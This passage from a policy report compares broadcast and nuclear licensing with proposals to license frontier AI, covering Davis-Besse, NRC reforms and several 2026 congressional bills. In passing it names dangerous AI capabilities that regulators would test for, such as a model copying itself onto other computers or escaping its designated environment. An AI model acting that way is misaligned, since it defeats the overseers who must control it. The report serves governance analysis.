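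The ruling is preliminary, and *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss* (Butts, 2026) reports that the FCC will appeal. AliKhan also refused ABC's request for a wider order against informal threats because the network had not specified what future threats it expected, according to *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC* (Kunzelman and Bedayn, 2026).

By then ABC had already changed some of its programmes, according to its lawyers. It put a Kimmel interview with a Democratic Senate candidate on YouTube instead of television, and its talk show *The View* stopped inviting candidates before the autumn elections. It also streamed a speech by Trump in July that it said it would not otherwise have carried. These claims come from one side in a lawsuit, but the effect they describe is plausible. The FCC had not taken away any of ABC's licences, but a company with so much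 to lose may give way long before a regulator has to prove anything. The power that lets officials enforce licence conditions also lets them demand things the conditions do not require, and AI licences would carry the same risk.

A vague condition makes this easier. A regulator has to produce a measurement to accuse a station of using the wrong frequency, but it can cite almost anything the station broadcast to accuse it of neglecting the public interest. Fixed renewal dates offer some protection because they stop officials from choosing when to review a station they dislike. The early-renewal rule removes that protection whenever the FCC can point to an investigation.

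### Tom Wheeler's case against licensing AI

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017 and oversaw more than three million radio licences of all kinds, became sceptical of licensing. His 2024 essay for the Brookings Institution, *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers*, responded to Sam Altman's call for an agency to license the most capable AI systems. Wheeler argued that broadcast licences were meant to encourage competition, fairness and a diversity of voices, but that the industry persuaded the government to weaken or drop these expectations. The licences kept competitors out and made their holders rich, and the holders used the resulting political power to protect themselves. He expected licences for large AI companies to have the same effects.

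Wheeler's account is first-hand testimony about regulatory capture, but it covers only part of what broadcast licences do. He does not suggest that they failed to control interference. The licence conditions that disappointed were mostly those that depended on a judgement about what a good broadcaster should do.

Wheeler still thought Altman's proposal was "two-thirds of the right idea". He supported its safety standards and an agency to enforce them, but wanted them to apply to everyone who offers AI, not just a few licensed companies. The essay's example is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that gave off a weak radio signal. The FCC set limits on the signal, but did not license children to own the toy or tell the manufacturer how to design it. Wheeler wanted AI rules to address harmful effects in the same way, and suggested that government, industry and civil society should develop them together.

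This is easier for a toy than for a general-purpose AI model. An engineer can measure the toy's signal on a bench, but whether an AI model is involved in fraud or discrimination depends on who uses it and for what.

Wheeler's other objection is that people can operate without a licence. Pirate radio stations are cheap to set up, and the FCC shut down one that consisted of a laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Wheeler expected open-weight models to make "pirate AI" possible in the same way. People can copy a model as often as they like, whereas radio frequencies are limited.

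The comparison may understate the difficulty. A pirate station has to broadcast to reach its listeners, and FCC staff can trace its signal by driving around with direction-finding equipment. A person running a downloaded model on a private computer need not transmit anything that would reveal it. In Wheeler's account, though, the pirates were weak local stations, and the open models were less powerful than the leading companies' models. Licensing the largest developers could still be worthwhile if the worst dangers came only from the most capable models and the developers kept those models' weights from being published or stolen.

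## How are nuclear plants and other hazardous sites licensed?

The United States has 95 operating power reactors, and a bad accident at any of them could force thousands of people from their homes. The nuclear regulator therefore has to find problems before they cause an accident, by examining designs, testing staff and studying small failures.

People who want to license AI often point to nuclear power. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, finds the comparison appealing because training a frontier model also takes huge, visible and expensive infrastructure, so governments could concentrate on five to ten companies. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat the American system as one model for licensing AI. It requires separate permissions to build a reactor and to run it.

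### One American reactor and its licences

The owner of Davis-Besse, a reactor on Lake Erie in Ohio, got a construction permit in March 1971. To get one, an applicant submits a preliminary safety analysis, which covers the site, the design and what would happen in an accident, such as a large pipe bursting. The regulator's engineers review it, an independent committee of experts gives advice, and local people can challenge the application at a hearing.

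As the plant nears completion, the owner submits a final version of the analysis and applies for an operating licence. Davis-Besse received one in April 1977 from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over reactor licensing two years earlier. Having two separate decisions lets building start before engineers have settled every detail, but a company may spend billions of dollars on a plant and then fail to get permission to run it. Since 1989 applicants have been able to apply instead for a combined licence, which settles most questions before construction begins.

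The people at the controls need their own licences, each for a particular plant. Candidates must score at least 80% on an exam of 75 multiple-choice questions. They must also show an examiner that they know the plant's equipment and can handle simulated breakdowns in a replica of its control room. Senior operators, who direct the others, answer 25 more questions. A licence lasts six years, but its holder must pass an operating test every year and a written exam at least every two years.

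The NRC also stations at least two full-time resident inspectors at each plant, who can enter almost any area without notice. It has traditionally reassigned them after at most seven years so that they do not grow too close to the staff they inspect.

An operating licence sets limits, such as the reactor's maximum power and how long it may run with a safety pump out of service. The owner needs a licence amendment to change these limits. The Davis-Besse plant got one in 2008 to raise its power by 1.6%. Owners can make smaller changes without the regulator's approval, provided they analyse the change and find no more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident.

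The first operating licence lasts up to 40 years. The NRC says Congress chose this limit for antitrust and financial reasons, not safety, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. An owner that wants another 20 years has to explain how it will deal with ageing equipment. Davis-Besse's owner applied in August 2010 and waited more than five years for the renewal, which runs until April 2037.

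### What the NRC charges

Congress requires the NRC to recover nearly all its costs from the companies it regulates, apart from certain excluded activities. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets two main charges. Companies pay $337 for each hour that staff spend on their applications and inspections. They also pay an annual fee of $5,554,000 for each power reactor, or $5,879,000 with the charge for spent fuel storage and decommissioning. Fees of all kinds supply about $819 million of the agency's $971.5 million budget.

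The NRC calculates the hourly rate by dividing $788.9 million, which covers salaries and overheads, by the 2.34 million hours it expects staff to spend directly on regulatory work. The rate rose from $318 in 2026, mainly because resignations left fewer working hours over which to spread the overheads. For the annual fee, the NRC divides the $527.6 million it still needs from operating reactors equally among the 95 of them, so each reactor that closes raises the fee for the others. The return of the Palisades plant in Michigan held down the 2026 increase.

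A reactor the size of Davis-Besse generates around seven billion kilowatt-hours a year, so its annual fee comes to less than a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour. Hourly charges are a bigger worry for a start-up with nothing to sell yet. Congress has given applicants with advanced reactor designs a lower rate, now $154 an hour, and taxpayers make up the difference. In 2026 the NRC introduced fixed caps on its charges for many reviews, which gives it a reason to finish them on time.

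### What operators must report

An operator has to send some reports within minutes or hours, so that others can act, and some later, so that others can learn. These are the main deadlines:

| Deadline | What the operator reports |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | A declared emergency, to state and local authorities |
| 1 hour | The same emergency, to the NRC |
| 4 hours | Certain other events, such as an automatic emergency shutdown of a running reactor |
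| 8 hours | Further events, such as serious damage to a safety barrier |
| 60 days | A written report on the event, its causes and what the operator is doing to prevent another |

The written reports seem to be more useful for learning. When the NRC (2021) considered dropping the rapid notices for non-emergency events, commenters generally agreed that this would not harm their organisations. Several from the industry said they relied mainly on sources such as the written reports. In September 2026 the NRC proposed new requirements for reporting non-emergency events, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026).

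### A warning that did not reach Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, five months after the Davis-Besse nuclear plant got its operating licence, a fault interrupted the flow of water to one of its steam generators. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it, then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through the valve, but a gauge made the system look too full, so the operators turned off the emergency pumps that were adding water. After about 20 minutes, they realised the valve was open and they blocked the leak. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, and it suffered no serious damage.

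The NRC investigated the event, as did Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at the company, wrote a memo urging it to tell customers not to turn the pumps off too soon. Colleagues questioned the advice, and the company never sent it. Inside the NRC, an inspector named James Creswell spent months pressing concerns about Davis-Besse and finally met two of the commissioners on 22 March 1979.

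Six days later, the same type of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, which was running at 97% power. The operators trusted the same misleading gauge and cut back the pumps, and more than two hours passed before anyone blocked the leak. About half the reactor's core melted. Little radiation escaped, and studies have found no clear effect on the health of people nearby, but the reactor never ran again.

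Because of the duty to report, the NRC knew that the valve had stuck, but nobody had the job of turning that knowledge into instructions for the operators of similar reactors. After the accident, the NRC set up an office to analyse events across the whole industry. The power companies also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which circulates lessons among plants and sends teams to evaluate them.

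### The hole in the reactor lid

In 2001 the owner of a plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in the metal tubes that pass through a reactor's lid. The NRC asked owners of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which then owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the plant next shut down for refuelling, in the spring. To persuade the NRC, it described its past inspections of the lid as more thorough than they had been. Crusts of boric acid, which reactors of this type carry in their cooling water, had kept inspectors from seeing parts of the lid.

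NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then accepted a compromise that let it run until mid-February 2002. In March, workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the high-pressure water.

The NRC kept Davis-Besse closed for two years and fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million. In 2006 the company admitted that its employees had made false statements to the NRC, and paid $28 million to avoid prosecution. The closure cost the company around $600 million, far more than the two penalties combined.

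FirstEnergy had a strong motive to mislead the NRC, because a frank report might have closed the plant immediately. But the NRC could have discovered the problem without a frank report. Rust particles had been clogging filters inside the plant, and workers sometimes had to change them every other day. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, later found that the NRC had considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it had inspected the company less and asked fewer questions. The NRC's inspector general found that NRC staff let the plant keep running in large part because they wanted to spare the company expense. The NRC's on-site inspectors could check what the company said, but this could only help if they recognised signs of a problem and their superiors were willing to act.

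### Britain's nuclear site licence

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) grants a licence to a particular company for a particular site. It attaches the same 36 standard conditions to every licence, which range from marking the site boundary to dismantling the plant. Most conditions set a purpose and leave the method to the company, which must make "adequate arrangements" and follow them. ONR decides whether the arrangements are good enough.

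Under these conditions, the company must produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe enough for its stated use and setting. Belfield suggests that governments might ask AI developers for something similar before a large training run. The company must also notify ONR of incidents and investigate them. The company decides who is competent to run the control room, and ONR inspects how it makes those decisions. In the United States, by contrast, the NRC licenses each control room operator.

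A British licence has no expiry date, but the company has to review the plant's safety periodically, in practice every ten years. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can also make the company wait for consent at important stages. The company building Hinkley Point C in Somerset got its site licence in November 2012, about 16 months after applying, but still needed ONR's consent before pouring concrete for the reactor building. ONR gets nearly all its income by charging operators for the cost of regulating them. Operators generally pay more for sites that need more attention, because ONR doesn't charge a flat fee for each reactor.

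American rules contain more fixed technical requirements than the British licence conditions, and many assume a reactor cooled by ordinary water, so applicants with other designs have had to ask for exemptions. The British conditions suit an unfamiliar design better because they barely mention technology, but they depend heavily on inspectors who understand the plant well enough to tell a sound argument from a poor one. A government licensing frontier AI would find conditions like the British ones easier to write, but it would need inspectors who understand AI systems that well.

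### Did licensing stop America building reactors?

The NRC approved no new power reactor for construction between 1978 and 2012. Critics blame licensing, with some justification, because reviews take years. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia waited from March 2008 to February 2012 for a combined licence for two more reactors. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says that preparing its first design for NRC approval cost more than $500 million, though this includes engineering it would have had to do anyway. The NRC received NuScale's application at the end of 2016 and completed the certification in January 2023.

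Changing the rules during construction can cost more than the licensing review. After Three Mile Island, the NRC imposed many new requirements, and companies had to redesign and rebuild parts of half-finished plants while paying interest on borrowed money. Delay can also harm people who live nowhere near a reactor, because if a power company burns coal when it cannot get a nuclear plant approved, the air pollution will kill some people.

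But orders for reactors were already falling before the accident. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the oil crisis of 1973, interest rates rose, and companies cancelled dozens of plants. Licensing is even harder to blame for the industry's more recent troubles. Vogtle's new reactors started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, more than eleven years after they were licensed, and the project cost around $35 billion, over twice the original estimate. In South Carolina, the owners of two reactors of the same design abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion, although they already had the licences. Other companies obtained licences for new reactors in Florida, Texas, Virginia and Michigan and never started building.

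Licensing made American reactors slower and more expensive to build, especially when requirements changed during construction, but faster licensing alone would not have revived the industry. South Korea also licenses its reactors, and it kept building them by repeating similar designs with experienced crews. The NRC now accepts part of the criticism. According to Power Magazine, the agency thinks some of the changes that Vogtle's builders had to get approved may not have been important to safety.

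### The reforms since 2024

In the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, Congress told the NRC to work more efficiently and cut fees for advanced designs. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which ordered a "wholesale revision" of the agency's rules and called for decisions within 18 months on new reactors and within 12 months on keeping existing ones running. By September 2026 the NRC had proposed nearly all the new rules, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, and it has since finalized some of them.

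Several changes make it quicker to get a licence. New rules, finalised in March 2026, cover any type of reactor, so unusual designs need fewer exemptions. Applicants can also use test data from demonstration reactors run under the Energy Department or the Department of War, but must identify how their own reactor differs, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Public hearings used to take years, often because they waited for the staff's technical review to finish. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that hearings will now run alongside the review and that most will finish in about a year. The safety standards stay the same, so this looks like a real saving of time.

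A rule announced in November limits the independent expert committee's work to new designs and significant safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). This change is harder to judge, because the committee will have more time for unfamiliar reactors but familiar ones will get less independent review.

The NRC is also checking existing plants less. In March 2026 it voted for a leaner inspection programme, and its staff estimated that yearly inspection at a typical reactor would fall from 2,018 hours to 1,245 (Nuclear News, *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*, 2026). By 2028 the plants' owners will lead their own security drills while the NRC observes (Nuclear News, *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026). The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies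 in the Reactor Oversight Process* justifies the changes on the grounds that plants have performed better since the present system began in 2000. That is a sensible reason to move inspectors away from things that rarely go wrong, but the same reasoning led the NRC to ask too little of Davis-Besse.

Some of the largest changes are still proposals. A package from July would let owners renew licences for 40 years at a time instead of 20 and make more changes to their plants without approval. The NRC hoped to consider a final version around the end of 2026. A separate proposal would drop the principle that plants must keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, even when doses are already below the legal limits. The September proposal on event reporting would also loosen the rules on licensing control-room staff.

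People have questioned whether the NRC is still independent. Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the agency will "make and own its decisions" and not rubber-stamp other departments' work, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposed rule for licensing reactors authorized by DOE, DOD*. As with broadcasting, the protection a licence gives depends partly on whether the regulator can refuse a president.

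### Chemical plants and explosives

An accident at a chemical plant can kill as many people as one at a nuclear reactor. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Yet neither Britain nor the United States has a general safety licence for major chemical sites.

In Britain, a company with large amounts of dangerous substances (25 tonnes of chlorine, for example) must send the authorities a safety report. The report must identify the major accidents that could happen and show that the company has taken all necessary measures to prevent them. The company reviews the report at least every five years. Inspectors visit, charge the company for their time, and can prohibit a dangerous operation. The authorities do not issue a licence, but the system is close to licensing for new sites, because the company must wait for the authorities' conclusions on its report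 before it builds one. It may also need planning and environmental permissions.

The American system is looser. Companies with enough of certain chemicals must analyse the hazards and file a risk management plan with the Environmental Protection Agency, but they can operate without the agency approving it first. In 2013 a fire at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, set off ammonium nitrate and killed 15 people. The depot had filed a plan for its ammonia gas, but ammonium nitrate was not on the list of chemicals plans had to cover. The federal workplace safety agency had last inspected the depot in 1985. A licence based on the same list could have missed the same danger, though an inspection before licensing might have caught it.

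In Britain, most companies that make or store explosives must get a licence from the Health and Safety Executive, the local authority or the police, depending on what they do and how much they keep. The licence limits the quantity and usually requires a safe distance between the explosives and other buildings. In the United States, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives licenses explosives businesses and checks the backgrounds of the people in charge and of employees who handle explosives. A manufacturer's licence costs $200 for three years, and its holder must report any theft or loss of explosives within 24 hours of discovering it.

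Explosives, unlike a chemical works, can be stolen and used far from where they were made. The authorities therefore need to know who has them, as well as whether the store is safe. The problem is worse for the weights of a frontier model, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place, so the owner may not know there is a theft to report.

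## Who has proposed licensing frontier AI, and on what conditions?

A law licensing frontier AI has to specify what needs a licence, which could be the data centre, the training run, the release of the finished model, or the company responsible for all three.

Smith illustrates the first three with Microsoft and OpenAI, which trained its models on Microsoft's hardware. Microsoft would need a licence for its high-performance data centres. OpenAI would then apply for one licence to train a model in an approved centre and another to offer it to customers. The regulator could set different conditions at each stage. The data centre would have to be hard to break into, and OpenAI would have to guard against insiders stealing the weights. OpenAI would test the model at regular intervals during training and monitor users' inputs and the model's outputs after release.

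Smith also describes simpler versions. A developer might need only one licence, granted before it started work, and have to meet its conditions throughout. Or the law might require a licence only for release, but make it depend on how safely the developer had trained the model. A regulator could then punish carelessness during training, but only afterwards.

A regulator that licenses data centres can find them because they are big, but their owners may not know what customers are computing there. A release licence doesn't cover models that developers use only internally. A training licence comes early enough to deal with both problems, but the regulator must decide before there is a finished model to test, so it can judge only the developer's record and plans.

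### Models or companies?

A licensing law also has to define which models it covers. Many proposals use a compute threshold, which applies a rule to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety plans but not licences, set the threshold at 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The governor vetoed it that September.

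In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that training computation is a poor guide to danger. In the month SB 1047 was vetoed, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. It was much better than other frontier models at mathematics and programming, and it improved further with more time to think. Some of its capability therefore came from computation done after training, which the bill's threshold ignored. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in the same subjects, yet the bill almost certainly would not have covered it.

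It is also hard to decide which computation should count towards the threshold. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so a law would have to say whether the repeated work counts. It would also have to say whether to include the computation used to produce artificial training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers could answer such questions, but they expect states to answer them differently and some developers to arrange their work to stay just below the threshold.

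One proposal would apply the law to companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computation, rather than to particular models. The United States already regulates banks and insurers as companies, because risky financial products change quickly. Company-wide rules could also address dangers that don't come from any one model, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system.

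Ball and Ramakrishnan are arguing about whom to regulate, and they take no position on what the law should require. If it required a licence, the choice between licensing models and licensing companies would matter most when the authority wanted to withdraw one. A developer that lost permission for one model would lose a product, but losing a company licence could close the business, and a regulator might hesitate to do that to a firm with millions of customers. A spending test could also miss a small firm that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model. Lawmakers can combine the two tests, as a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 does.

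### The first proposals

Sam Altman made the best-known early proposal on 16 May 2023, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee. When Senator John Kennedy asked what rules he would write, Altman suggested a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. The agency would set safety standards and test for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could copy itself onto other computers. Independent experts would check that models met the standards. Altman said he did not want to slow down small start-ups or open-source projects, and thought licences were needed for more powerful future models, not those of 2023.

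Another witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, wanted rules for particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. Later that month, Microsoft went further than Altman by proposing, in *Governing AI*, to license data centres as well as the most capable models.

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who led the subcommittee, published their framework in September 2023. It covered general-purpose models as sophisticated as GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, and AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test its models before deployment, control its training data and report incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants, and its staff would face strict rules on conflicts of interest, to reduce the risk of regulatory capture. The framework was a short outline and did not specify what result a model needed in the tests, how soon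 a company had to report an incident, or who would pay for the oversight body.

In 2025 the two senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would stop developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. In September 2026 they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

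Researchers were more cautious about licences than Altman was. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023), whose many authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, gave three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent a deployed model from causing harm, and models can spread quickly once someone publishes or steals the weights. The paper recommended safety standards, along with registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing. A regulator with the power to impose penalties might then be enough to enforce the standards.

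Anderljung and colleagues proposed licences only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules seemed inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the risks justified. Models have become far more capable since then, so the same reasoning could now support licences it did not support before.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing could make the world more dangerous. Developers cannot ensure that everyone uses a general-purpose model safely, so in Howard's view a regulator could guarantee safety only by keeping the full model from most people. The few companies and governments with access would become much more powerful than everyone else, even if the regulator were honest and competent. But wide access, which Howard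 prefers, works only if it helps defenders at least as much as attackers. That is plausible for software, where anyone can install a fix, but less so for a new pathogen, because making and distributing a vaccine takes months.

In August 2024, *Certified Safe* proposed approval regulation for only the largest AI projects. A developer would need approval twice, once before large-scale training and again before deployment, and monitoring would continue after release. The first approval resembles the permit to build a nuclear plant, and the second resembles the licence to run it. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that it would be difficult to define how safe a model has to be, to run reliable experiments on it, and to stop developers from deploying models without approval.

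Political support for such ideas then faded. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how OpenAI openly supported licensing and how the US government came to worry more that regulation would slow AI development. Altman also changed his position, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for the country's lead in AI.

By June 2026 OpenAI had published a blueprint for federal regulation that included a government check on frontier models. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of the blueprint, warns that the check would be effective only if the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

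### ControlAI's three licences

The strictest scheme comes from ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligent AI. Its proposal, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, would turn national AI safety institutes into independent regulators that issue three kinds of licence.

A developer would need a training licence for any run above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the SB 1047 threshold. It would have to submit detailed plans for reducing risks, including how it would shut down a system that proved too dangerous.

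Data centres and cloud companies would need a compute licence if they could perform more than 10^17 operations per second. They would have to track their hardware and know who their customers were. About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, can reach that threshold, but a data centre of that size would need more than three years to complete a training run of 10^25 operations. The regulator would therefore have to license many data centres that no frontier developer would use for a large training run. However, the low threshold would make it harder for a developer to avoid notice by spreading its work over several small sites.

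The third licence would cover applications built on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic if the application did not make the model significantly more capable, so the regulator would not have to examine every customer-service chatbot.

ControlAI would also bar all developers, even below the thresholds, from building AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks or AI without a safety case. They could not let AI systems improve other AI systems, or build any system able to escape its designated environment. If a developer broke these rules, the regulator could take away its licences, delete its systems and pursue criminal charges.

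These grounds for withdrawal are clearer than those in most proposals, but some would be hard to apply. Regulators would have to decide when a model had surpassed human intelligence, though models are often better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The ban on AI improving AI would also prohibit work that Ball and Ramakrishnan say frontier developers are eagerly pursuing. ControlAI intends this, but it means the proposal would limit progress as well as check safety.

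### The bills before Congress in December 2026

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major bills on frontier AI, one still a discussion draft. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) found in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

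**The MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced this bill on 3 December. It would create a deployment licence, which developers would need before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call it a "full-on licensing regime" and say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does without a licensing law. Independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private auditors licensed by the government, would assess the developers.

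Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the **SAFE AI Act** on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed. Because Maloy is a Republican, the bill is the only one of the three proposals with support from both parties. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them to customers or internally. Schiff had suggested something similar in September. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he called independent monitors inside companies one of the most promising ideas he had heard.

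The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government safety standards and let the commerce secretary block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that companies would have to report incidents and could face civil penalties. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

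The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities or how much the developer puts into making them, and require "meaningful human oversight" of the work. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. No driving or broadcasting regulator can do anything comparable. The nearest equivalent in the older licences may be the limit on a reactor's power output, which the operator needs permission to raise.

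The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed, but most of the act's other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the act's biggest problem, because models improve so quickly. But a new regulator needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, or it may start with a backlog, as Britain's driving examiners did in 1935.

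Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version of the **FRONTIER Act** in July 2026. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, they had developed it in about seven weeks from part of a longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later substantial modification. PolicyRisk, a service that summarises bills, reports that the requirements also depended on a company's size, with thresholds at $50 million and $5 billion.

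The July bill required registration, a published safety framework and an annual audit, and gave developers 72 hours to report an incident. Developers did not need permission to train or release a model, but the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict one that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to PolicyRisk, anyone who defied such an order faced a civil penalty of up to $10 million and up to ten years in prison.

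Under the July bill, auditors needed licences but developers did not. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, welcomed this because competing auditors could improve their methods and the government could revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable. The bill held both developers and auditors to a single standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk.

Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on 19 November. The new version keeps the private auditors and the government's power to block dangerous models, and according to Hashim and colleagues it sets no binding federal safety standards. The main provision it drops is the July bill's override of state safeguards, which the advocacy group ARI had called controversial. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. Hashim and colleagues do not mention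 the July bill's 72-hour deadline, company-size thresholds or penalties, so these may not have survived.

ARI had also criticised the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. When a company misleads its regulator, as FirstEnergy did about Davis-Besse, an employee may be the first person able to correct the false information.

The bills differ on who should test the models. MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on private auditors, while SAFE relies on government staff. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a good argument for government staff in its critique of OpenAI's blueprint, which also relies on private assessors. It says that with only about five frontier developers to examine, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new auditing industry. Hiring that team would be difficult because, as Smith notes, people who understand machine learning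 mostly work in companies and universities. Private auditors would have to recruit the same people, but could probably pay them more.

### China's filing system

China already has something close to a deployment licence. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, as most chatbots could, the company must carry out a security assessment and file details of the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

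Under Chinese law this is a filing, but it works like a licence because, in practice, officials review and test a service, and the company has to wait for them to accept it before a full public launch. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 and opened it to the general public on 31 August, about two weeks after the rules took effect.

The regulator had accepted 302 filings by the end of 2024. Companies that build an application on someone else's filed model can usually register with local officials through a simpler process. Similarly, ControlAI would approve most applications automatically.

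A technical standard from February 2024 requires a company to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Assessors put at least 1,000 of these to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of another set that it should answer, so a company cannot pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

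Many of the 31 risks concern what a chatbot says. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as encouraging people to overthrow the government, and other groups cover discrimination and personal rights. The scheme is good evidence that a government can examine hundreds of AI services before release and apply a numerical pass mark, but much weaker evidence that a regulator could find out whether a model would help someone make a weapon. It also gives officials far more direct control over speech than an American broadcast licence does.

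A provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities, who can suspend the service if the provider breaks the rules. The measures do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China, so they require no licence for training and do not cover a dangerous model used only inside a company.

### The conditions side by side

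In this table, "silent" means a proposal does not mention a condition. "Not discussed" means neither the sponsors' announcements nor Hashim and colleagues mention the condition, although the bill itself may.

| Proposal | What needs a licence | Fee | Proof | Reporting | Who decides | Grounds for refusal or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023 | Work above a set level of capability | Silent | Tests for dangerous capabilities, independent audits | Silent | New agency | Breaking safety standards |
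| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Companies developing advanced or high-risk AI | Silent | Risk management, tests before deployment | Incident reports, no deadline | Independent oversight body | Failure to maintain the required programmes |
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Deployment, and perhaps development, at the highest risk | No amount set | Risk assessments, outside scrutiny | Reports to the regulator | Government regulator | Failure to meet safety standards |
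| Smith, 2024 | Data centre, training and deployment | Silent | Security measures, repeated tests | Risks found after release | Existing department or new agency | Unsafe behaviour, unresolved problems |
| *Certified Safe*, 2024 | Large-scale training, then deployment | No amount set | Experiments on the model | Monitoring after release | Government regulator | Insufficient evidence of safety |
| ControlAI | Training, data centres and applications | Silent | Risk plans, safety case | Silent on incidents | National AI regulator | Breaking a listed prohibition |
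| MONITOR Act, 2026 | Release of an advanced model | Not discussed | Assessment by private auditors | Not discussed | New Commerce regulator | Model is dangerous |
| SAFE AI Act draft, 2026 | No separate licence described, but models must pass before deployment | Not discussed | Tests by government evaluators | Incident reports | Commerce Department | Missing the standards, unacceptable danger |
| FRONTIER Act, revised 2026 | Private auditors | Not discussed | Independent evaluation | 72 hours in the July version | Auditors assess, Commerce can block | Model is dangerous |
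| China, since 2023 | Public generative AI services (by filing) | None in the measures | Security assessment with numerical pass marks | Illegal content | Cyberspace Administration | Failing the assessment, breaking content rules |

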